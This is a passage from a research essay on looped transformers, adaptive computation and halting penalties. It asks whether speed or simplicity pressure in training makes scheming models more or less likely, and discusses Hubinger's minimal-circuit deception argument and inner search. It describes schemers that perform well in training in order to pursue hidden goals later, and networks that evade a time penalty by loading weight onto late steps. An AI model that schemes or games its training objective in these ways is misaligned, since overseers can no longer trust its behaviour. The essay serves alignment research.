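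That number depended on how many passes the researchers allowed in training. With four cards and n shuffles, the speeds were:

| Passes allowed in training | Slowest speed that finishes in time | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 shuffles per pass | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Training thus found a procedure just fast enough to meet the deadline. We would expect this if speed acts as Hubinger's "hard cap", which limits maximum time but doesn't reward finishing early. A prior on average time would have favoured the faster procedures even when the deadline was loose.

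Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn slower procedures because each step is simpler. Their results on tracking whether a count is odd fit this explanation. Handling an extra bit adds hardly any difficulty to that task, and models never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, however many passes they had. But the researchers didn't show that training could have found the faster procedures just as easily under a loose deadline, so the slower ones may have been easier to find.

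The left-to-right procedure also explains why extra passes help and how they can hurt. Small models trained to handle 32 shuffles of four cards in about eight passes got 69% of positions right after eight passes. After 16 passes, the procedure had time to reach the end, and accuracy rose to 97%. It fell to 78% after 48 passes.

It is less clear that weight sharing is what makes models choose this procedure. For the method that ordinary transformers learn, Zhang and colleagues rely on other researchers' work. They also trained their own models with an effective depth of 12 and between one and 12 separate sets of layer weights, and tested them on 64 shuffles, twice the training length:

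| Comparison | Task | One shared set | Twelve separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parameters | Four cards | 21% | 15% |
| Equal parameters | Five cards | 10% | 5% |
| Equal width | Four cards | 21% | 26% |
| Equal width | Five cards | 10% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that sharing is essential on the harder task, because every model with three or more separate sets of weights stayed at chance when parameter counts were equal. But equalising the parameters meant making the untied models much narrower. At equal width, and so equal compute, the untied models did better than the fully shared ones, and models with a few separate sets did best. In this experiment, sharing made better use of a fixed number of parameters but didn't improve extension to longer problems at equal compute, unlike in Kohli and colleagues' experiments.

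### Different operations from the same weights

The card-shuffling models kept a steady pace, but a looped model can also change what it does from one pass to the next. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained two-layer blocks to follow a path through ten nodes and name the node eight steps from the start, grading only the final answer. They then decoded the models' predictions after each pass. In one model with eight passes, the prediction moved mostly one node per pass on some inputs and mostly two on others. In models that had to finish in six passes, it moved at irregular speeds. On all these inputs, the prediction stayed at the correct node once it got there.

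The weights were the same throughout, so the difference had to come from the state that entered the block. To test this, Wu and colleagues froze a trained model and inserted a small linear layer that adjusted the state before one extra pass. This layer acts on each token separately, so it can't follow the path itself. One version of the layer made the frozen block advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2%. Another made it advance by two nodes in 98.2% of cases.

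Much of this choice depends on attention, which determines the positions a model reads from. When the researchers copied attention patterns from two-node runs into one-node runs, the share of two-node answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the other direction raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The researchers chose models whose predictions had moved at both speeds, so the test doesn't measure how common such models are.

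A block that stores two operations and a way to choose between them takes more information to describe than a block that stores one. Training on final answers didn't remove the extra operation, which suggests that such training leaves the description, as well as the running time, longer than necessary. Accuracy fell to 56.3% when the one-node adjustment was used three times in a row, so a block can perform an operation reliably once without producing a state from which it can repeat that operation.

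### Repetition in Huginn and Ouro

Huginn and Ouro are much larger and were trained on ordinary text, so researchers can't compare their passes with the steps of a known solution. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) instead measured how a small change in the state at one layer affects the state at a later layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. They wanted to know whether a looped model is "one programme run repeatedly" or just a deeper network that reuses its weights.

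Both descriptions fit. Measured relative to the end of a pass, Huginn's layers had almost the same average effect on different passes. Measurements for the eighth and twelfth passes had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, against 0.43 when the researchers misaligned them by one pass. In Ouro, the similarity was 0.885 when aligned and 0.716 when not. But measured relative to the model's final output, the effect of an Ouro layer was no more similar to its own effect on other passes than to the effects of other layers, so a layer's contribution to the output depended on when it ran.

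The figure for Huginn is weaker evidence of a repeated procedure than it seems. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a model reaches a fixed point, all further passes appear identical under this kind of measurement, whatever the model did before. Huginn's answer to a question such as "What is the capital of the country famous for sushi?" is readable after two or three passes, so much of the similarity between the eighth and twelfth passes may come from passes that only maintain an answer.

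Wang and Reid also tested what maintains the answer across passes. When they stopped feeding the input back in from the eighth pass, the answer faded within one pass. When they swapped in the input from a prompt that differed by one word, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the swap as late as the twelfth of 16 passes. On these short prompts, Huginn recomputes its answer from the input and carries information forward for only about two passes. This behavior resembles Labovich's input-dependent fixed points. If Huginn behaves the same way on long problems, it can't build up a result over 16 successive steps.

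Ouro repeats its work in another way. It is trained on the prediction at the end of every pass, so each pass turns its conclusions into a state from which the model can predict the next token, and the following pass works out the intermediate ideas again. For a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, the idea of Italy first appears in the second pass, and the third and fourth passes work it out again. The researchers tried to change answers by replacing an intermediate idea inside the model. This worked in 38% of trials when they replaced it in passes two to four, but in only 21% when they replaced it in the second pass alone, because later passes often restored the original answer.

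After the third pass, Ouro's top next-token prediction matched its final prediction 92% of the time. So for most tokens, the last pass confirms an answer instead of taking another step. The two models differ in their training, loop size and treatment of the input, so these tests don't show which difference causes the contrast.

### When training finds a repeated procedure

Weight sharing makes every pass apply the same function, but to a different state. If training grades only the final answer, the model can go through any intermediate states that lead to it. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by training five pairs of models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair was trained on the final answer alone, and the other also had to name the next node on the path after every pass. When run for one more pass than in training, the models trained on the final answer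 alone stayed at the same node, while the others moved on by one. With a linear layer added to request a single step, the models graded on every pass took that step in 100% of cases and the others in 66.5%. The same architecture can therefore learn either to repeat a step or to hold an answer, depending on what training rewards.

Grading every pass doesn't guarantee a procedure that developers can extend, though. Wu and colleagues trained Ouro to remove pairs of words with opposite meanings one after another. They trained it on up to four removals, then fitted a linear layer to extend it to eight, still in four passes. The version graded only at the end reached 98.0% on the longer problems. The version graded on every pass reached only 7.8%, because it had learned to make one removal per pass and four passes were too few.

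The order of training also matters. On the hardest card task, which uses all 120 arrangements of five cards, Zhang and colleagues' smallest models never learned to combine even two shuffles under the standard schedule. When the researchers taught somewhat larger models to combine two shuffles before giving them longer lists, all ten runs learned a procedure that worked at twice the training length. Revealing one shuffle per pass to force the models to work from left to right didn't help on the five-card tasks.

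How far a learned procedure extends also depends on how much of the input is available to each position. In Zhang and colleagues' prefix-sum models, each position had access to the whole string. The best of these models extended from 32 bits to 128, but all failed at 256. Labovich's models reached 512 bits with attention limited to a window of five positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar restriction explains why an older type of recurrent network also reached 512 bits, since it keeps distant parts of the string from affecting each step.

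Chance also has a large influence on whether a run learns a procedure that extends to longer problems. On an easier five-card task that uses 60 of the arrangements, only 8 of 22 runs learned to follow a chain of shuffles, and the rest never got past the second position. On prefix sums, two of four runs extended beyond 32 bits. Kohli and colleagues found similar variation when they used ordinary random starting weights. Of five runs with the same settings, one was stable but gained nothing from extra passes, one was stable and solved longer chains, and three improved to varying degrees before further passes made them worse. They reduced this variation by initializing the block so that it leaves its state unchanged.

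This variation matters for the argument about schemers because Hubinger assumes, in his case from simplicity and speed, that similar training runs reach much the same solution. In these small looped models, runs that differed only in their random starting point often learned different things. Zhang and colleagues got reliable results by starting from a model that already had the procedure. All four such runs on the 60-arrangement task learned the procedure under a new limit on passes and adjusted its speed to match that limit. What a looped model learns can therefore depend on what it learned earlier, even when a short, general procedure would fit the data.

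## When does adaptive depth act as a speed prior, and what does that cost?

Adaptive depth lets a model stop early, but it acts as a speed prior only if training also penalizes extra passes. Zhang and colleagues' card-shuffling models worked just fast enough to finish within their limit, because nothing in their training rewarded finishing sooner. Huginn, Ouro and the Loopie models were also not penalized for extra passes while they were learning to predict text.

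### Four ways to train a loop

| Training regime | Example | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of passes | Loopie | Caps the maximum |
| Random number of passes | Huginn | Rewards having an answer early, but charges nothing for passes |
| Learned halting, no halting penalty | Ouro | Lets the model stop early, but doesn't reward it for doing so |
| Learned halting with a halting penalty | Universal Transformer | Penalises the average |

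Training with a random number of passes acts somewhat like a speed prior. The model can't reduce the number of passes it gets, but an answer that is ready early is right on more of the draws. Suppose the number of passes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8. A procedure that needs three passes gets too few on about 1% of draws, while one that needs eight gets too few on about 45%. Training therefore favours the faster procedure, though this pressure fades once the answer is ready on nearly every draw. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe Huginn's distribution as softly favouring earlier halting.

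How developers sample the number of passes during training also affects whether a model can give a usable answer early. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with a mean of eight passes. When they drew a separate number of passes for each text instead of one for the whole batch, a small model's loss after a single pass fell from 8.99 to 3.38, while its loss after eight passes hardly changed, from 2.97 to 2.98.

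### Adaptive Computation Time

The oldest of the common halting methods comes from Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. It adds a halting unit to a network that can repeat a step, and works as follows for each input:

1. After step n, the halting unit computes a number hₙ between 0 and 1 from the network's state.
2. The network stops at the first step, N, at which the sum h₁ + … + h_N reaches 0.99.
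3. Each step before the last gets the weight hₙ. The last gets the remainder, R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_{N−1}), so that the weights add up to one.
4. The network's output is the weighted average of its outputs at all N steps.
5. Training adds τ × (N + R) to the loss, where τ sets the price of time.

If the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps, so N = 3. The weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where the last weight is the remainder R, and the penalty is τ(N + R) = 3.2τ. Since N changes in jumps, gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Instead, it reduces R by raising the earlier halting values, until their sum reaches the threshold without the last step and N falls by one.

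Without the penalty, Graves expects a network to run for as long as it can, because more steps help it avoid errors. The form of the penalty also matters. Graves also tried treating the halting values as probabilities and penalising the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to keep that number low while still running for many steps. They set the first value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and stopped much later. With a first value of 0.98 and a stop at step 20, for example, the expected number of steps is only about 1.4. The last output then has a weight of just 0.02, but the networks made it large enough to dominate the average.

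A commenter on *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* worried that a network could avoid a time penalty on later steps by scaling up their outputs in this way. Graves's experiments show that this can happen when the penalty is on expected steps. The N + R penalty is harder to evade because it counts all 20 of the same network's steps.

### PonderNet and its price per step

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, average the losses at different steps instead of the outputs. A large output at a late step then can't make up for a wrong one at an early step. Their method has these parts:

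1. After step n, the network gives a prediction and a number λₙ, the probability that it stops now if it hasn't stopped already.
2. The probability that it stops at exactly step n is pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).
3. Training computes the loss of the prediction at every step up to a maximum, and averages these losses with the weights pₙ.
4. It then adds β × KL(p ‖ prior), where the KL divergence measures how far the network's stopping probabilities are from a prior distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty.
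5. When the trained network is in use, a random draw after each step decides whether it stops.

The prior is geometric, which means that it gives the same probability of stopping, λ, at every step. The probability of stopping at step n is then λ(1 − λ)^(n−1), and the mean is 1/λ steps. For a network that always stops at step n, the KL divergence is:

−log₂ p(n) = −log₂ λ − (n − 1) log₂(1 − λ)

This penalty grows linearly with n. With λ = 0.2, the first step adds 2.32 bits and each further step adds 0.32. Going from 64 to 128 steps therefore adds 20.6 bits, compared with one bit under Levin's rule.

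The factor β makes the penalty much smaller. Banino and colleagues set it to 0.01, so those 64 extra steps would add only about 0.2 bits to the loss. They would be worth taking if they raised the probability of the correct answer by more than about 15%, for example from 50% to 58%.

For a network that stops at varying steps, the penalty is:

KL = −log₂ λ − (average n − 1) log₂(1 − λ) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is higher when the stopping time is less predictable. The penalty depends on average time, but it is also lower when the stopping time is spread over several steps. Banino and colleagues wanted this spread because it makes the network try different numbers of steps. They argue that simply minimising the number of steps isn't necessarily a good objective.

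They tested the method by training a network to tell whether a 64-element list contains an odd number of ones. With a prior mean of ten steps, the network settled at about three. It failed only when they set λ to 0.9, which makes the prior mean about 1.1 steps. So the network could use fewer steps than the prior mean, but a prior that favoured a single step strongly enough stopped it from learning the task.

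### A charge per input, not per program

A prior over programs applies once to a whole program, however many examples the program processes. A halting penalty applies to every training example and doesn't depend on the program's length, so the two can favor different solutions.

On the earlier map with red and blue exits, where each question takes eight steps, a table of single steps for 1,000 places takes up about 20,000 bits. A table of all two-step moves takes up about 40,000 bits but needs four passes instead of eight. Levin's rule treats halving the time as equivalent to saving one bit, so it strongly favours the smaller table. PonderNet's penalty, with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.01, adds only about 0.013 bits for the four extra passes, but it does so on every question. After about 1.6 million questions, the added penalty exceeds the 20,000 bits that the smaller table saves.

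A halting penalty can therefore work against the preference for short, repeated procedures that weight sharing seems to create. This calculation assumes that training weighs a stored bit the same as a bit of loss, which nobody has shown for real networks.

The penalty also counts only passes, so extra work that fits into the same passes adds nothing to it. And because the penalty depends on the average number of passes, a schemer that reasons at length only occasionally would incur very little of it.

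### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro's exit gate uses the same kind of stopping probabilities as PonderNet. Any probability left after three passes goes to the fourth and final pass. At inference, the model stops processing a token once the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold the user chooses, so a lower threshold saves computation.

Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform prior, which gives each of the four passes a 25% probability of being the last. Encoding the stopping pass therefore takes 2 bits whichever pass it is, so the prior favors neither early nor late stopping. They wanted the gate's decisions to reflect the difficulty of the input instead of a general preference for less computation.

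In Ouro, the penalty instead discourages the model from always using every pass. Without it, training would shift probability towards later passes, because they usually predict better. Those passes would then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which would shift still more probability to them, until the model always used every pass. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence equals 2 bits minus the entropy of the stopping probabilities, so it penalises always stopping after one pass just as much.

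Zhu and colleagues introduced a preference for stopping early only in a later stage, which trained the gate alone. They measured how much each pass reduced the loss on a token, and set the gate's target probability of continuing to:

w = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99%, one of 0.005 gives 50%, and no improvement gives 44%. So a useless pass produces only a mild signal to stop, although these signals add up over several passes.

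The language model's weights were frozen during this stage, so the preference for speed could affect where a computation was cut short, but not which computation the model had learned. For the argument about schemers, this is the important difference between Ouro's gate and a speed prior.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, didn't add the missing pressure either. The fast software that Zhu and colleagues used to generate answers needs a fixed number of steps, so in one attempt they fixed the number of passes at four. In another, they simulated early exits from full four-pass runs. Neither attempt improved the model. After training with four passes, the model still sometimes stopped earlier, and they don't know why.

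### Loops in each layer, with extra memory

An experiment in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) only partly supports Graves's claim that unpenalised networks run for as long as they can. Each layer of a 12-layer model could repeat separately, up to three, five or seven times, with halting probabilities like PonderNet's but no penalty on time. Early layers learned to repeat little and later layers more. The number of repeats began to rise only once the model's predictions had reached a certain quality, which was similar whatever the maximum.

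Each layer's output was a weighted average over all permitted repeats, so a low "expected" number of repeats means that later repeats had little weight, which isn't quite the same as a choice to save time. The repeats also changed the model's state very little at the start of training, and the model had to learn to make them useful.

Frey and colleagues also gave some models memory banks, which are lists of learned entries that a layer can look up. The banks add about 10 million parameters to a model of about 200 million. For maths, the researchers measured how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

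| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Maths, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 repeats | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers, up to 3 repeats, memory banks | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 layers, run once | 52.3% | 1.801 |
| 36 layers, run once, wider to match the memory | 53.5% | 1.761 |

Looping helped more with maths, but the untied models with equal compute remained better at commonsense questions. The memory result depends on how the gates that control access to the banks are initialised. The table shows the best of three settings, and commonsense accuracy was only 47.2% when the gates started nearly closed.

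A model with memory banks can either store something or recompute it, which is the trade-off at the centre of Shavit's argument. The later layers read more from memory and also repeated more, so at least in this small model, storage and computation complemented each other instead of trading off.

### Budgets that the user sets

A developer can also train a model to work at several depths and leave the choice to the user. Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, give the shared block two extra inputs on every pass: how far along the computation is, and how large a step to take. Eight passes might each cover an eighth of the way and four passes a quarter. In training, the model runs the full route and a randomly chosen shorter one. The loss is:

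loss = full-route loss + 0.1 × short-route loss + 0.1 × difference between their final states

The model has no halting unit, and every token gets the same number of passes. Nothing penalises the full route, but the other two terms reward short routes that reach nearly the same result.

The researchers compared untied models with a LoopFormer model that stores three layers and uses the same amount of compute. Accuracy is averaged over ten language tasks, and lower perplexity is better.

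| Layers applied | LoopFormer accuracy | Untied accuracy | LoopFormer perplexity | Untied perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 44.8% | 45.3% | 10.28 | 9.49 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 44.9% | 11.12 | 9.98 |
| 6 | 40.4% | 42.7% | 14.30 | 11.13 |

Halving the compute cost LoopFormer about one point of accuracy, and halving it again cost more than three.

A simpler way to make short runs useful is to add early exits to a plain looped model. That model's perplexity was 11.66 after half its passes and 11.60 after all of them, so the second half added almost nothing, while a looped model without exits reached 10.91. The early-exit model's states also changed less from pass to pass than LoopFormer's, which Ciccone and colleagues interpret as stagnation. Training a model to answer early can thus reduce what it does with its later passes, even when nothing penalizes them.

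### Whether harder inputs get more passes

Learned halting responds to difficulty. When Graves trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, they used more steps where the next character was hard to guess, such as after a space or at the end of a sentence. But overall, the extra steps didn't improve prediction much. The Universal Transformer also used more steps on average when a question required more facts.

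Banino and colleagues tested whether this would continue beyond the training data. They trained PonderNet to judge whether lists with 1 to 48 non-zero elements contained an odd number of ones, then tested it on lists with 49 to 96. Its average number of steps rose from about three to five, and its answers were almost always right, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance.

A model's computation can reflect difficulty without a learned stopping rule. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models trained with fixed weights on the loss after each pass. It reports that the models stayed uncertain for more passes on harder expressions, even when these were harder than any in training. Stopping when the model was confident gave 99% accuracy with about 1.5 passes on average. That result came from geometric loss weights with λ = 0.3, which emphasise early passes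 and made useful predictions appear sooner.

How much Ouro's performance drops when it stops early depends heavily on the task. The table shows the 1.4-billion-parameter model's results when every token gets the same number of passes. A version of Ouro trained to write out its reasoning attempted OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Passes | MMLU | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 2.2% |
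| 2 | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 66.8% |

Stopping after three passes instead of four costs about one point on either test, while stopping after one makes the competition problems almost impossible.

The gate achieves higher accuracy than a fixed mix of depths with the same average number of passes. At an average of 2.5 passes per token, the model scored about 66% on MMLU after the gate's separate training and about 64% before it. Giving half the questions two passes and half three would yield about 63.6%. So most of the advantage came from the stage that explicitly trained the gate on when a pass was worth the compute. A simple rule that stops when the model's state has almost stopped changing came within one or two points of the trained gate.

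*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports a similar benefit on grade-school maths problems. For both Ouro and Huginn, letting tokens stop separately beat a fixed depth at every average number of passes. A gate could also predict a token's exit one pass ahead without losing accuracy.

A lower average number of passes doesn't always mean less computation, because computers process many tokens together. Suppose 63 tokens stop after two passes and one needs eight. The average is 2.1, but if the program keeps all 64 in step until the last one finishes, it does eight passes' worth of work for each. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) makes this point and notes that one reported saving of 50% was estimated from skipped passes, without measuring running time. In that case, a developer who wants to save money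 has a reason to reduce the maximum number of passes within each batch, and gains little from lowering the average.

This is one reason *LT2* (2026), a study of more efficient looped models, uses a fixed number of passes in pretraining. The other is that a halting penalty can make the average number of passes shift suddenly during training.

### Raising the limit only when needed

A developer can deliberately apply speed pressure without a halting unit. Shavit proposes starting with few passes and training until progress stops. If the model still does badly, the developer adds a few passes and trains again, repeating this until performance is good enough.

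Shavit expects this schedule to favour the honest program over the simple deceptive one, because the deceptive one needs extra time to plan. There should therefore be a time limit within which only the honest program can finish. At each limit, training searches for the simplest program that does the task in time, and a program too slow for that limit isn't yet a candidate.

The size of each increase in the pass limit matters. Suppose the honest program needs 20 passes and the deceptive one needs 23. Raising the limit from 18 to 20 allows only the honest program, but raising it from 16 to 24 allows both, and training may then select the simpler one.

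The schedule also limits only the maximum number of passes. On a problem that needs five passes, a model with a limit of 20 has 15 to spare. Zhang and colleagues' card-shuffling models learned to work up to eight times as fast when their limits were tighter, so a limit that excludes a slow schemer might lead training to a faster one. But models that already had a general procedure kept it under a new limit and only adjusted its speed. If the same holds for goals, a model that becomes honest under a tight limit might stay honest when the developer relaxes it. Nobody has tested the schedule for this purpose.

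Developers may adopt similar schedules for ordinary reasons. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a guide to training looped language models, proposes raising the maximum depth one pass at a time. In a three-pass model, the third pass would be added only in the second half of training, so that the second pass learns something useful before difficult tokens can skip past it to the third. Unlike Shavit's schedule, this one adds the pass at a set time, whether or not the model performs well.

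### Whether speed pressure harms generalisation

Hubinger's main objection to speed priors is that they favour solutions that fail on new inputs. His example is a program that simulates balls bouncing in a box. If the balls in the training data mostly collide with close neighbours, the fastest program checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls mix. A simplicity prior would favour a general rule for any two balls, because singling out neighbours takes extra code. More varied training data would reveal the shortcut's errors, so the objection is strongest where the data leave out cases that matter later.

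He also cites double descent, in which a network's errors on new data first fall as the network grows, then rise to a peak around the size at which it can only just fit all its training data, then fall again. Larger networks take more computation to run, so choosing the fastest network that fits the data would mean choosing one at the peak.

Hubinger gives a reply to his own argument, and a reader made a similar one. The usual double-descent experiments make networks wider without making them deeper. The extra units in each layer can run in parallel, so a wider network needs hardly any more sequential steps. Other experiments had found that language models perform about equally well over a wide range of width-to-depth ratios. A penalty on depth might therefore do little harm, even if a penalty on total computation does. This reply supports only speed priors that count circuit depth or maximum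 time.

Looped models separate the two quantities even more clearly, because a developer can reduce the number of passes without removing parameters. Such a model can have barely enough time for its task but far more parameters than it needs to fit the data. The double-descent argument doesn't show that this combination generalises badly. At fixed compute, the losses of Prairie and colleagues' language models followed a smooth curve with a single best number of passes. This doesn't test the argument, because language models normally don't fit their training text perfectly and so don't reach the point where the double-descent peak appears.

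Graves's experiments provide more direct evidence that time pressure hurts performance. When judging whether a count was odd, networks with lower time penalties learned faster and made fewer errors. The average error was below 5% for penalties up to 0.03, compared with almost 40% for a network that couldn't take extra steps. Under weak penalties, correct solutions varied widely in running time, so training didn't push all of them to be fast. Graves speculates that stronger penalties made networks process larger chunks of the input at each step.

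Hubinger also worries that developers would have to find the right strength for a speed prior, and the evidence supports him. Graves found networks "quite sensitive" to τ and saw no obvious way to choose it. When Banino and colleagues repeated the task with somewhat different training settings, Adaptive Computation Time succeeded at only a few values of τ, all within the range that had worked for Graves. PonderNet was much less sensitive to its prior.

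### The price of depth

Shavit thinks that a moderate speed prior does little harm, and that it arises anyway because developers have limited budgets. If they double the number of passes, they have to train on fewer examples.

Prairie and colleagues measured this trade-off for models of 140 million and 370 million parameters. For a model of fixed size, the best average number of passes at each compute budget grew roughly as compute to the power 0.4, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.78. Ten times the compute calls for about 2.5 times as many passes and six times as much data. For the smaller model, the best number of passes rose from two at the lowest budget to ten at the highest, which was 64 times as large. At the lowest budget, using all the compute for more data gave a slightly better benchmark score than looping, 7.9 against 7.6. At the highest, looping scored better,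 16.2 against 15.0.

So limited budgets do restrict depth, but the restriction loosens as budgets grow. A developer also can't easily make up for shallow training later. The loss after T passes, in a model trained with an average of μ, closely followed:

loss = floor + Z × e^(−zT/μ)

Z and z are constants fitted to the data. Each extra pass brings the loss closer to a floor set by training, and the gains had nearly stopped when T reached μ. A developer who trains with few passes to apply speed pressure therefore loses most of the benefit of running the model for longer.

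These results hold the number of parameters fixed. When developers can add parameters, they may prefer to use their compute on separate layers. At equal compute and depth, Schwethelm and colleagues found that loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than in untied models with two passes, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), a model that looped its layers twice also did worse than an untied model with twice the stored depth, by 0.006 bits per byte with the least data and 0.012 with the most. Both comparisons keep effective depth the same, so they measure the effect of sharing weights rather than the effect of depth.

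That disadvantage may be smaller for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and untied models on maths word problems and variable-tracking exercises, though the models may have been too small to show one.

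## Does recurrence make internal search more likely?

Hubinger's schemer does well in training because it plans to, and planning requires internal search. A model made only of fixed habits could have bad habits, but it couldn't work out that scoring well now will get it more gold coins later. If looping makes a general planning procedure easier to learn, it could make schemers more likely even if it doesn't affect models' goals.

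### Why search might be compact

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the best-known reason to expect internal search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. The training process is an optimiser, and the network it produces could be one too.

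Their main argument is that search compresses good behaviour. Suppose the way out of a maze passes 2,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of the right turns takes 2,000 bits, while a program that can solve any maze might take 500. A strong enough preference for short programs would favour the general solver, even if the training data contained only that maze.

They also expect search to pay when situations vary. In a toy model, they measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options:

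selection per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total number of bits of selection that training can do, and N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The model does x bits of search in each situation, and training uses f(x) bits of selection to build a model that can do this. One more bit of internal search is therefore worthwhile if it takes fewer than N more bits of selection. If it takes 100, it is worthwhile with 1,000 situations but not with 10.

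Hubinger and colleagues expected penalties on description length to favour internal search. They expected penalties on time to disfavour it, because a time penalty favours working out useful rules during training rather than at run time. They listed weight sharing among the sources of simplicity bias, and thought recurrent networks were more likely to search because they can perform a wider range of computations. A looped model is recurrent and shares weights. But gradient descent must also be able to reach a search procedure through small improvements, and a partly formed one may be useless.

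### The computation that search uses up

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that the shortest program is often very inefficient. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. A network can't use such methods because it is limited to perhaps 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation it uses for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly. The post argues that gradient descent probably doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. It makes an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

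The disagreement is partly about what counts as search. The post uses the word to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best, as standard route-finding algorithms do, often with millions of candidates. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Human problem solving fits Wentworth's definition but hardly fits the post's, because people solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and drawing analogies, and may directly evaluate only a few dozen options.

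Wentworth's sense is the relevant one for scheming, because a schemer doesn't have to compare millions of plans to conclude that it should do well in training. The objection about computation is therefore weaker against the planning that scheming requires than against search in general.

### What a loop changes

A simple search repeatedly proposes an option, evaluates it and keeps the best so far. If each round takes five layers, an untied model needs 50 layers to run ten rounds in sequence. A looped model, as in the map example, needs only five because it reuses the same layers each round, as long as its state keeps track of the best option.

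A five-layer block looped to a depth of 50 layers does the same amount of computation as an untied 50-layer model, but it has room for fewer specialised rules. Using layers for search therefore displaces fewer of these rules in the looped model than in the untied one.

How much looping helps depends on the type of search. After ten passes, a model that tries one random option per pass has the best of ten, which is about 3.3 bits of selection (log₂ 10). A model that halves the remaining options on each pass gets 10 bits. After 20 passes, the figures are 4.3 and 20 bits. Looping therefore helps most when each pass builds on the previous one's results. An ordinary transformer already uses the same weights at every position in the text, so it can evaluate several independent options in parallel without looping.

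### Can the fastest solution contain a schemer?

If search takes time, a strong enough speed prior might rule it out. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem would ever contain internal search. Christiano had hoped that something similar was true of daemons.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit could behave deceptively:

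1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image according to these training data".
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. We can join the tasks into one large task that starts each episode in a randomly chosen one and never moves between them. A circuit gets the same average score on the large task as on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.
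4. The smallest circuit for the large task therefore runs a deceptive policy whenever an episode starts in the bad task.

The fastest way to search for a policy doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. Suppose an honest policy takes 10,000 steps to find and 90 to run, while a deceptive one takes 9,000 to find and 100 to run. The deceptive policy is slower to run, but finding and running it takes 9,100 steps in total, compared with 10,090 for the honest one. A speed prior on the whole system thus favours policies that are easy to find. Hubinger suggests that these will tend to be simple, because real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, so a speed prior on the whole system can produce a simplicity prior on the policies it finds.

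A commenter pointed out that every step of the proof would still follow if "deceptive" were replaced with any other description of a policy, such as "always turns left". The proof requires only that a smallest circuit for some set of tasks be deceptive on one of them, whether or not the circuit performs search. The converse is trivial, because a set can consist of a single task. So the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent, and the case for deception rests on the premises. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but answered that its premises are plausible because of the story about search.

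Another commenter doubted that the fastest solution would search at all. They argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the answer down, but the fastest program could contain whatever the search would have found. Hubinger replied that a circuit needs gates for every stored answer, so with enough tasks a learning procedure of fixed size becomes smaller than a table. He expected, for example, that little could beat something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter still thought a combination of good rules of thumb would be faster.

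Looping makes Hubinger's first premise more plausible, because a looped model needs extra weights to store more answers but not to repeat a search step. A halting penalty wouldn't necessarily help, since it counts the total passes spent finding and running a policy. If the model can find and run a deceptive policy in 32 passes, the penalty favours that policy over an honest one that takes 40 passes to find and one to run. Hubinger left open whether some other penalty could make the inner search favour fast policies too. He still thought a speed prior might be part of a solution.

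### Planning in agents that play Sokoban

Some of the most detailed evidence of planning in recurrent networks comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving them a search algorithm or a model of the game.

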